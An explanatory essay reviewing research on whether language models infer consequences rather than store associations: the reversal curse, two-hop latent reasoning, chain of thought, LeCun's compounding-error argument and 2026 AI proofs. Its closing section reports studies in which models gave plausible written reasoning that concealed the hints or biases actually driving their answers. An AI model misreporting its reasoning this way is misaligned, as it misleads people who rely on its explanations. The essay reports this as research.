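Lin and colleagues' training encouraged this sort of shortcut, because every question of a given type had the same target. GPT-3 got most multiplications of the same type as 10 × 10 wrong, so its correct answer to that question could be given a low confidence. As a check, they trained a simple classifier using only the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written. The classifier did clearly worse than GPT-3 on multiplication and division, but its Brier score was almost as good on questions with several right answers.

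Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, propose estimating how well a hallucination predictor could score from the question alone and subtracting this from its actual score. The remainder should reflect information about the model itself. They conclude that existing prediction methods depend heavily on shortcuts in the questions. The subtraction is approximate because it assumes that the question and the information about the model contribute separately to the score.

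Kadavath and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text and trained each to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly. Then they looked only at the questions that just one of the models got right.

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average prediction of its own success | 46.3% | 40.8% |
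| B's average prediction of its own success | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer. If the models had learned only how hard each question is in general, both should have been more confident on the same set. But the differences in confidence were only about six percentage points, so the models' predictions probably also depend a good deal on general difficulty.

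Seo and colleagues say that people, unlike models, can recognize when they lack knowledge. They cite psychological research but don't compare people and models on the same questions. According to that research, people judge whether they know something partly by how much comes to mind and how easily. These cues are also indirect, so someone who remembers Prescott as the MP for Hull might feel sure that he was born there.

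### Signals of familiarity

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a similar cue inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once.

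One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The "known" feature responded to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The type of question cannot explain the difference, because the wording around the name can be identical.

The features also affected the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller chatbot, it declined nearly all questions, even about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously said it didn't know. They had found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have taught the chatbot to use a signal that next-token training had already produced. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and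 in Llama 3.1 8B.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that a model's mechanism for recognizing a person's name works separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. A model could therefore recognize a name, fail to retrieve the right fact and still answer confidently.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this gap causes errors driven by real associations. For example, a model might correctly say that Barack Obama studied in Chicago, then use the same association to say that he was born there. To identify such errors, they blocked information about the name from reaching the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed an error as driven by association if the prediction changed more than it did for the average correct answer.

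In Llama-3-8B, standard detection methods were poor at separating errors driven by association from correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69, but did well on other errors, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. When the researchers trained the model to decline questions, it declined only 33 per cent of those that led to errors driven by association, compared with 82 per cent of those that led to other errors.

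Association accounted for about 29 per cent of the model's errors on the people and things with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, but about 1 per cent of its errors on those with the least-viewed pages. Prescott's supposed birth in Hull looks like an error of this kind. Sobieszek and Price's view of models still holds up fairly well for these errors, since the model's internal signals give little warning that the plausible answer is false.

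## Whether models infer consequences from facts they have learned

Several early critics thought that text predictors could only store which words tend to go together, and never worked out what follows from what they had read. A model that says Prescott was born in Hull, for example, is relying on an association between two names.

### Trophies, grape juice and logic

For his 2020 essay in The Gradient, Marcus had GPT-2 continue the openings of short passages. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In another, four plates hold one cookie each, and GPT-2 gave the total as 24 cookies. Marcus also supplied the premises that A is bigger than B and that B is bigger than C, and had GPT-2 complete the conclusion about A. It wrote that A is bigger than B, which only repeats a premise.

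Marcus also tested whether GPT-2 could infer a speaker's language from a place. It continued "I grew up in Rome" by making the speaker fluent in Italian, and it did equally well with Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. But it gave the expected language for only one of five other places, choosing English for Hamburg and Spanish for Cleveland. These items are weak evidence, weaker than the trophy items, because people rarely mention that they are fluent in their native language.

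The best-known example comes from Marcus and Davis's essay on GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review, which gave the model short stories to continue. In one, someone with a bad cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit trousers were stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. In a third, the narrator left some clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were. GPT-3 added only that there were a lot of them.

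Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 had written about death because phrases about death often follow "You are very thirsty. So you drink it." They wrote that it "does not infer that grape juice is a drink", although they accepted that it could learn patterns of wording consistent with this fact. This qualification makes their claim hard to test, because they could attribute any correct answer about grape juice to correlation.

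In logic, P follows from "P and Q" whatever P and Q are, because the rule depends only on the form of the sentence. Veres (2021) argued in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* that a neural network makes this inference only through a statistical association in its training data, so it would fail when P and Q were complex formulas it had never seen. Veres also argued that the network could not combine P and Q into "P and Q" without specific training.

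But Veres relied more on a different argument, which assumes that the models succeed. They write computer code well, and people designed code to have an explicit grammar, so the models' success with English can't show that English lacks one. Veres called this argument "more powerful and permanent" than attempts to prove that networks can't do particular tasks, and recalled that a famous critique of early neural networks lost its force once researchers built better networks.

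### Rewording and retests

Marcus and Davis expected readers to object that GPT-3 could solve many of these problems if someone worded them differently, and they gave an example. They put the grape juice story after an introduction explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and gave GPT-3 two answers to choose from. It correctly chose "safe". They countered that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work.

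That is a fair complaint about reliability, but it doesn't support the claim that GPT-3 never infers anything. The original wording also reads like the start of a story, and when a story mentions that a character can't smell a drink, the drink is often poisoned. A model could therefore have learned that grape juice is harmless and still predict a death. A single correct choice between two options is also weak evidence that a model can infer, since guessing would be right half the time.

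In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 of their tests. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the problems to be hard and had dropped any that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, answered reasonably.

Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander reran six of the problems GPT-3 had failed on a newer version. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not decline. They ran 80 of their examples on the new version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate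 had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, the old version had correctly answered seven, but the new one answered five.

The grading was strict. One answer about a diner with soup and no spoon was judged fine except that it suggested asking for a fork, and it was marked as a failure. Other failures were clearer. In one problem, a photograph shows both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 answered that the photograph was taken no earlier than 1928. That follows from Warhol's date of birth, but GPT-3 missed the more important point that no genuine photograph could show both men.

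*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes a more favourable retest. It gave GPT-3 the questions Marcus had asked GPT-2, but set them in an imagined conversation in which the physicist Stephen Hawking always answers correctly. GPT-3 answered them all well. As with the grape juice example, the new framing made a correct answer the natural continuation.

As with LeCun's table, we would learn little from retesting today's models, because the problems have been online since 2020. Even in 2020, nobody could easily check whether GPT-3's training data contained something close to a given answer. To test whether a model infers consequences, researchers need facts that they know never appeared together in its training data.

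### Separating inference from memory

Prescott was born in Prestatyn, which is in Wales. A model's correct answer that he was born in Wales may come from combining these two facts, or directly from a biography in its training data.

Invented facts avoid this problem. Suppose researchers train a model on some documents stating that Nora Velling was born in Dunvale and on others stating that Dunvale is in Ireland, but on none stating which country she was born in. If the model is asked for that country and answers "Ireland" more often than chance, it must have combined the two facts.

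The model could do so in writing, by first recalling the town and then the country. The next section covers this practice, called chain of thought. The stricter test is whether the model can answer immediately. Researchers call this out-of-context inference, because the facts come from training rather than the prompt.

Models infer consequences much more easily when the facts appear in the prompt, even if the facts are made up. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) note in *The Reversal Curse* that a model such as GPT-4 can infer "B is A" perfectly well when it reads "A is B" in its prompt. This counts against Veres's prediction, at least for simple inferences, because it shows that a model can apply a pattern of reasoning to names it has never seen. The critics' claim has held up better when the facts are in the model's parameters.

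### Facts in reverse

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 others with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. They added 30 more facts in both orders to give the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible.

The largest GPT-3 model could recall the facts only in the order it had learned them.

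| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model might have learned the reversed facts without stating them, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at its probabilities. When they gave the model the description from a fact it had learned with the name first, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did a model trained on more than ten times as many examples. A model that had learned "Nora Velling was born in Dunvale" would be no more likely to give her name than a random one when asked to name a person born in Dunvale.

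They suggest an explanation based on next-token training. When a model learns to predict "Dunvale" after "Nora Velling was born in", training changes how it processes Nora's name. That sentence doesn't train the model to predict "Nora Velling" after "Dunvale", so the model need not store the fact in a form that works both ways.

Results from models trained differently support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts text from left to right, with GLM, which learns to fill in gaps. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama 0 per cent. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact. This greatly improved the models' results on reversed facts.

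So not all systems that learn from text have this failure. But neither remedy shows that a model can infer the reversed fact, because both train the model to predict the start of a sentence from its end.

For real facts, the evidence is less clear. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it a parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it could not name her son. OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to avoid discussing private individuals, which could explain the gap, but Llama base models had no such training and were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

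People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's. Models' failure to recall facts in reverse is easy to overlook in ordinary use because popular facts appear in training text in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues point out that the failure persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare.

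### Two facts, no written steps

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran an experiment much like the one with Nora. They invented 693 chains of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the chains, they also trained the models on the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to teach them to connect two facts. They held back the combined questions for the other 243 chains as a test.

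The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly. They could usually answer new questions that combined them if they first wrote the spouse's name, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two open models assigned the right city no higher probability than a city taken from another question.

One possible cause is the order in which a model retrieves facts. Information passes through its layers once, from first to last. To name Nora's country without first writing out the town, the model has to retrieve "Dunvale" in an early layer and use it to retrieve "Ireland" in a later one. If Nora's birthplace is stored in layer 20 and Dunvale's country in layer 10, the model retrieves "Dunvale" too late to use it in layer 10.

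If this were the only problem and models stored facts at random depths, about half of the answers should still be right. To test the idea, Balesni and colleagues trained only the early layers of Llama on the first fact in each chain and only the later layers on the second, but the model still failed. They also rewarded it for representing the intermediate name at a middle layer, but it did not learn to do this for new questions.

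The result changed when they presented the facts differently. The table applies their conditions to Nora.

| How the model gets the facts | Immediate answer to "In which country was Nora born?" |
|---|---|
| Both facts invented, in separate training documents | No better than chance |
| Both facts invented, in the same training document | Better than chance |
| Both facts in the prompt, among facts about ten other people | Better than chance |
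| Nora's birthplace invented, but the town is Galway, which the model already knows is in Ireland | Right about 20 per cent of the time |

If the facts a model must combine appeared in the same training document, a correct answer is weak evidence of inference. When "Nora", "Dunvale" and "Ireland" always appear together, training can link Nora directly to Ireland, which is the kind of word association the critics described.

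The last row is much stronger evidence. Here Balesni and colleagues linked invented people to real things, such as a favourite programming language, and then asked, for example, who created a person's favourite language. Nobody had ever written about the invented people, so Llama could not have memorized the answers. It had learned about 65 per cent of the real facts, which limited its score. A score of 20 per cent therefore means it connected the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it had learned both.

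This refutes the claim that a language model can never combine separately learned facts without writing out its reasoning. It also shows that the choice of test facts can easily mislead researchers. They would conclude that models can't do this at all if they used only invented facts, and might mistake memorized answers for inferences if they used only famous ones.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns one representation of "Dunvale" for outputting the word and another for looking up facts about the town. Writing the name down would solve this, because the model then reads it back as input. But this doesn't explain why the model does so much better when one of the facts is real, and they don't know the reason.

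### Changing a fact and leaving its consequences

Similar failures appear when researchers change a learned fact by editing a small part of a model so that it answers a particular question differently. The edited model may answer "Bergen" when asked for the town where Nora was born, but still answer "Ireland" when asked for the country. A person who learned that she was born in Bergen would also stop believing that she was born in Ireland.

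Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, *MQuAKE*, to test whether a model edited to change one fact also changes its answers about the consequences. In one of their examples, a model that learns of a new British prime minister should also give a new answer about who is married to the prime minister. They found that the editing methods of the time were good at changing the fact itself, but the edited models did very badly on questions about its consequences. Editing also has trouble with reversed facts, and Berglund and colleagues describe a method whose changes worked in only one direction.

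These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because an edit is a small, artificial change. A model may also have learned from other documents that Nora Velling was born in Ireland, and changing her town would not change that separate fact. But the results suggest that a model's knowledge is less connected than a person's, and that correcting one answer can leave others false.

### Conclusions that help prediction

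In some experiments, however, models have drawn conclusions that no training document states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. No document identified the city, and a single distance would fit many places. The model could still say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning.

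They also trained models on pairs of numbers in which the second number was an unnamed function of the first. The models could then write a definition of the function and calculate its inverse. Other models learned from individual coin tosses whether a coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns, but word association explains it poorly.

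A model may work out the name of a hidden city but fail to reverse a sentence. A likely reason is that identifying the city makes the training text easier to predict. Suppose the documents gave the distances from Dunvale to Dublin, London, Oslo and fifty other cities. A model could memorize each distance separately, or it could represent Dunvale as Galway and get them all nearly right from the geography it has already learned. Next-token training rewards the second solution. But inferring that Nora was born in Ireland doesn't help a model predict the sentence "Nora Velling was born in Dunvale", so training doesn't reward that inference.

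If this is right, the critics were right that prediction doesn't reward inference for its own sake, but they overlooked the cases in which inference is the best way to predict.

Training can also directly reward two-step answers given without written reasoning. Wang and colleagues (2024, as described by Balesni and colleagues) trained small models on artificial facts for far longer than the models needed to memorize them. Eventually the models began to answer new two-step questions, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. However, they could not combine facts that had never appeared in any two-step training example, and each example was only three tokens long, very unlike ordinary text.

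### Writing out the consequences

In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave models the same invented facts either in a prompt or through further training, then tested them on reversals and simple logical deductions. Overall, models drew consequences more flexibly from facts in the prompt. There were exceptions. For example, models given further training sometimes did well on reversals that were part of a larger body of connected knowledge.

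Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because a model with both of Nora's facts in its prompt can use them together without retrieving either from its parameters. A possible remedy is to have the model write out the consequences while the facts are in its prompt, then train it on what it wrote. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding such inferences to the training data improved results.

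*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for teaching models the consequences of facts. The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything that follows from them. The method starts with a statement, prompts the model to write other statements that follow from it or contradict it, and trains the model on those that seem true. Given a trusted statement that Nora was born in Galway, the model might write that she was born in Ireland, and after training it could give that answer without working it out again.

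The method can also start from a statement that the model wrote itself, which may be false. In that case, the model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the method keeps the logically consistent combination whose estimates have the highest product.

Suppose a model has written that Prescott was born in Hull and gives this a 0.6 chance of being true. It then writes that he was born in England, which follows from the first claim, and rates this at 0.3. It also writes that he was born in Wales, which contradicts the first claim, and rates this at 0.8.

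- If the Hull statement is true, then England must be true and Wales false. The product is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.036.
- If the Hull statement is false, the most probable combination has England false and Wales true. The product is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.224.

The method rejects Hull, although the model originally rated it more likely than not. The model has used other things it had learned to correct this error, without any new information from outside.

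Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with true and false claims about people, places and things. Accuracy rose from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent without any human labels. But when they trained the model only on the initial statements, leaving out the consequences and contradictions, it reached 80.0 per cent. The remaining 3.5 points are within the variation between runs, so most of the gain on this test may have had little to do with deduction. The consistency check seemed to matter, since accuracy was 77.5 per cent without it.

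When it started from trusted statements, the method improved accuracy by 3 to 26 per cent across three benchmarks, which included tests of reversed facts and of the consequences of edited facts. A model can therefore learn the missing consequences, but in these experiments researchers had to get it to write them down.

### Silent inference in newer models

Early work gave mixed evidence on whether larger models would get better at making inferences without writing out the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" to test whether a model internally recalled the singer, Stevie Wonder, and whether stronger recall helped it use what it knew about his mother. For some kinds of question, they found signs of both steps in more than 80 per cent of prompts,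 but on average the evidence for the second step was only moderate. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

Models have since improved. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built new questions that combine facts models had already learned in ways few people would write about. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which the inventor Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86.

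| Model | Two facts combined | Three facts combined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so this skill does not improve with every new model. These models have also had extensive post-training, so the results don't show how much of the ability comes from next-token prediction. But hardly any text connects Tesla with radon, so the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model only stores associations.

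The critics were closer to the truth about how fragile silent inference is. Gemini 3 Pro still got 40 per cent of the two-step questions wrong, although each required only two familiar facts. A person who found the Tesla question difficult would probably write down "86" and then look for the element, and a model that can write before it answers can do the same.

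## Whether written reasoning overcomes the limits of prediction

When GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812, it gave its answer immediately. Most people would write down some partial results first:

- 1,241 × 100 = 124,100
- 1,241 × 20 = 24,820
- 1,241 × 3 = 3,723
- 124,100 + 24,820 + 3,723 = 152,643

Researchers call such steps a chain of thought when a language model writes them before its answer.

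### Why writing the steps helps

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in a row before it outputs anything. LeCun considered this a basic flaw. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that a model uses the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. But he also said that the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer, so a model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more.

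The extra computation helps because everything the model has written becomes input for the next token, so each step can build on earlier ones. If a model with 92 layers answers immediately, the first token of its answer can depend on at most 92 successive layers of processing. If it writes 200 tokens first, that token can depend on more than 18,000. The text serves as the model's working memory. As *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out, the model has no separate mental state that carries over from one token to the next.

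*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites proofs that standard language models can compute more when they write a chain of thought, and that some multi-step tasks can be learned only if the training text includes the steps. Limits on what a model can work out in one pass therefore don't necessarily apply when it writes out its reasoning. But the proofs don't guarantee that a model will learn to write the right steps.

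### From worked examples to rewards

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google measured how much written reasoning steps improve a model's answers. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, before a new question. This raised the accuracy of PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, from about 18 to 57 per cent on a collection of school mathematics problems. Small models gained little or nothing. PaLM had trained only on next-token prediction, so its ability to use the steps must have come from that training.

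A base model writes out steps because worked solutions in its training text look that way, and it imitates bad solutions as well as good ones. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains it to favor the good ones. The model writes, say, sixteen solutions to a problem with a known answer. A program compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs tests if the task is to write code. Training raises the probability of the tokens in successful solutions and lowers it for those in failed ones. Unlike the log loss, this reward depends directly on whether the answer is right.

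OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model trained this way, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1*. It had trained one version, R1-Zero, directly from a base model without showing it any worked solutions. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 edition of a mathematics competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its solutions also became longer, and it began to recheck its steps, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the layout.

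### The argument that errors compound

If a model can slip at every token, writing more gives it more chances to go wrong. LeCun made this objection in a lecture at Harvard on 28 March 2024. "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed," declares a slide from LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*. Autoregressive models are those that generate text one token at a time. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, and let n be the number of tokens. Then:

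P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

The table shows the results for an error rate of one token in a hundred. In the last column, the model corrects 95 per cent of its errors, which reduces e from 0.01 to 0.0005.

| Length of text | No errors repaired | 95% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 61% |
| 10,000 tokens | Effectively zero | 0.7% |

LeCun wrote on his slide that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He had made similar criticisms before. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) credits the best-known version to a paper he wrote in 2022. He was still calling autoregressive LLMs doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

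The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Suppose a model writes ten texts of 1,000 tokens each. Nine contain no errors, and the tenth goes wrong early and contains a hundred. The average error rate is one in a hundred, but 90 per cent of the texts are right, compared with the 0.004 per cent the formula gives. Real errors probably cluster, because most tokens in a solution are easy and a few decide whether it succeeds.

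The assumption that errors are permanent is even less realistic for written reasoning. A model that writes a wrong number can correct it later, and only the final answer has to be right. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* accepts the algebra but examines whether the formula describes real systems that have a way to check their work.

Even with repair, a model becomes more likely to fail as its output gets longer. As the last column shows, a model that misses one error in twenty will almost certainly fail over 10,000 tokens. To do very long tasks, a model needs several chances to catch each error, or an outside check that lets it discard failed attempts.

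LeCun partly anticipated this. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), notes on a talk he gave that May, mentions that a planner or a chain of thought on top of the model could solve the problem. In the 2024 interview, he expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but thought their design would be "extremely different from auto-regressive LLMs". Models trained to reason appeared six months later, but he was wrong about the need for a major redesign, since DeepSeek-R1 still generates its text one token at a time. Rewards for right answers take such models beyond what most early critics had in mind, but LeCun's argument still applies to them because it is about how a model generates text.

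### A failure in the training itself

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the compounding argument leaves out a deeper problem. The argument depends on training producing a model that is nearly always right about the next token, and they found a simple task where this doesn't happen.

In this task, the model sees a shuffled list of one-way links between numbered points and has to write the route from a start to a goal. Several paths lead away from the start, but only one reaches the goal. A small example might be:

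5→2, 7→3, 3→9, 7→5; start 7, goal 2

The answer is 7, 5, 2. The model has to work out where each path leads before it can choose 5 over 3, but after writing 5, it can find the 2 by following the only link that leaves 5.

During training, the model always receives the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, a practice known as teacher forcing. It soon learns to get every token after the first choice by looking up the next link, so it can learn to plan only from the first choice. Suppose finding the right path takes five operations, and the model could use any of ten at each stage. Only one of the 100,000 combinations works, and a nearly right combination does no better than a random one.

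Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples until the models made no mistakes on those examples. On new examples of the same size and shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random, with about 50 per cent accuracy for two paths and 20 per cent for five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, nearly all the models followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The failure occurred in both GPT-2 and Mamba, which have different internal designs, so it seems to come from the training method.

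Two changes to the training helped. One made the models write the route backwards from the goal. Even small models learned the task this way, because only one link leads into each point. The other hid the earlier part of the answer, so that the models could not look up the next link from it. This worked only on some of the easier graphs.

The reversed route is effectively a chain of thought. A model that first writes 2, 5, 7 can then write the route out in the right order. But ordinary text often leaves such steps out, so a model trained on it may not learn to write them. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a novelist who works out a backstory before writing the conflict that comes first in the book. They conjecture that a model trained on such novels would introduce conflicts at random and then force a resolution, but they have not tested this.

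Training on rewards avoids teacher forcing, since the model works from its own earlier tokens and the reward depends on the result of the whole attempt. It can teach a model to write the missing steps, as long as the model sometimes writes them by chance. So Bachmann and Nagarajan found a weakness of next-token training, but not a limit on what a model that produces one token at a time can do. They point out that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could reproduce any pattern of text, including one that requires planning.

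### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics now provides the strongest evidence that models can work out consequences. A proof consists of conclusions drawn from earlier statements, and a model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) describes as a famous 80-year-old problem in discrete geometry. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Paul Erdős showed in 1946 that large grids with carefully chosen spacing do somewhat better, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. His conjecture is about how fast the number of pairs grows as the number of points increases, so the model had to prove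 something about ever larger sets of points rather than find a single arrangement. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth matching with the function y = x³. The function gives a different output for each input and is continuous in both directions, but its inverse, the cube root, isn't smooth because it is infinitely steep at zero.

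To disprove the conjecture, the model needed a space that matches the sphere continuously and a proof that no smooth match exists. Since nobody can try every possible match, the proof uses an invariant, a property that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. If the invariant differs between the space and the sphere, they cannot match smoothly.

OpenAI published this proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GeekRadar reports that the checker accepted it, with no steps left unproved. The Lean proof shows that at least one such "exotic" sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many, and give a second proof of the main result using objects called lasagna modules. The mathematician Kim Morrison, who helped invent these modules, has started a public project to check the second proof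 in Lean. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) is delighted that the proof follows a programme Morrison helped develop.

So the model used published ideas to reach a new conclusion. Roman Sauer noticed the same thing in October, when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. The technique appeared in the solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". The correlations between words that Marcus and Davis saw in GPT-3 can't plausibly explain this.

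Most of the models' results in mathematics are not counterexamples, although the unit distance and Poincaré results are both disproofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

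djbinder also counted how many of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved. The total for the six months to early December was 32, more than for the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Not long before, people had mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, and djbinder links to the study behind the mockery. LeCun's 2024 slide had cited the same study in support of his formula.

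The October results also test that formula directly. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. To have even a 50 per cent chance of writing a million tokens without an error, a model could make only about one error per 1.4 million tokens. The models much more likely made many errors, then repaired them or abandoned the attempts that contained them. Some of the tokens probably belonged to separate attempts, which the formula does not cover, but being able to start again is part of why the errors aren't fatal.

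### Whether the steps explain the answer

The validity of a proof does not depend on how its author found it. In other settings, people may want to know whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. For example, a doctor who reads a model's reasons for a diagnosis will want to know whether the model used those reasons to reach it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. In one experiment, they reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. Biasing prompts of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent.

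Models trained to reason are not reliably better at reporting how they reached an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. Training on checkable answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. This is unsurprising, since rewarding correct answers does not directly reward an accurate account of how the model found them.

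These experiments used questions that the models could answer without writing anything. When a model can't reach an answer in one pass, as with Balesni and colleagues' pairs of invented facts, the written steps must help produce it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this dependence in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The answer usually changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Larger models tended to depend less on what they had written, probably because they could solve more of the problems without it.

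The role of the written steps in the 2026 proofs is harder to know. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI released a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 October results.

### When nobody can check the answer

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that standard benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch's tasks take more effort to grade, and they also require models to gather context and use tools. In October, the two leading models averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's grading scheme.

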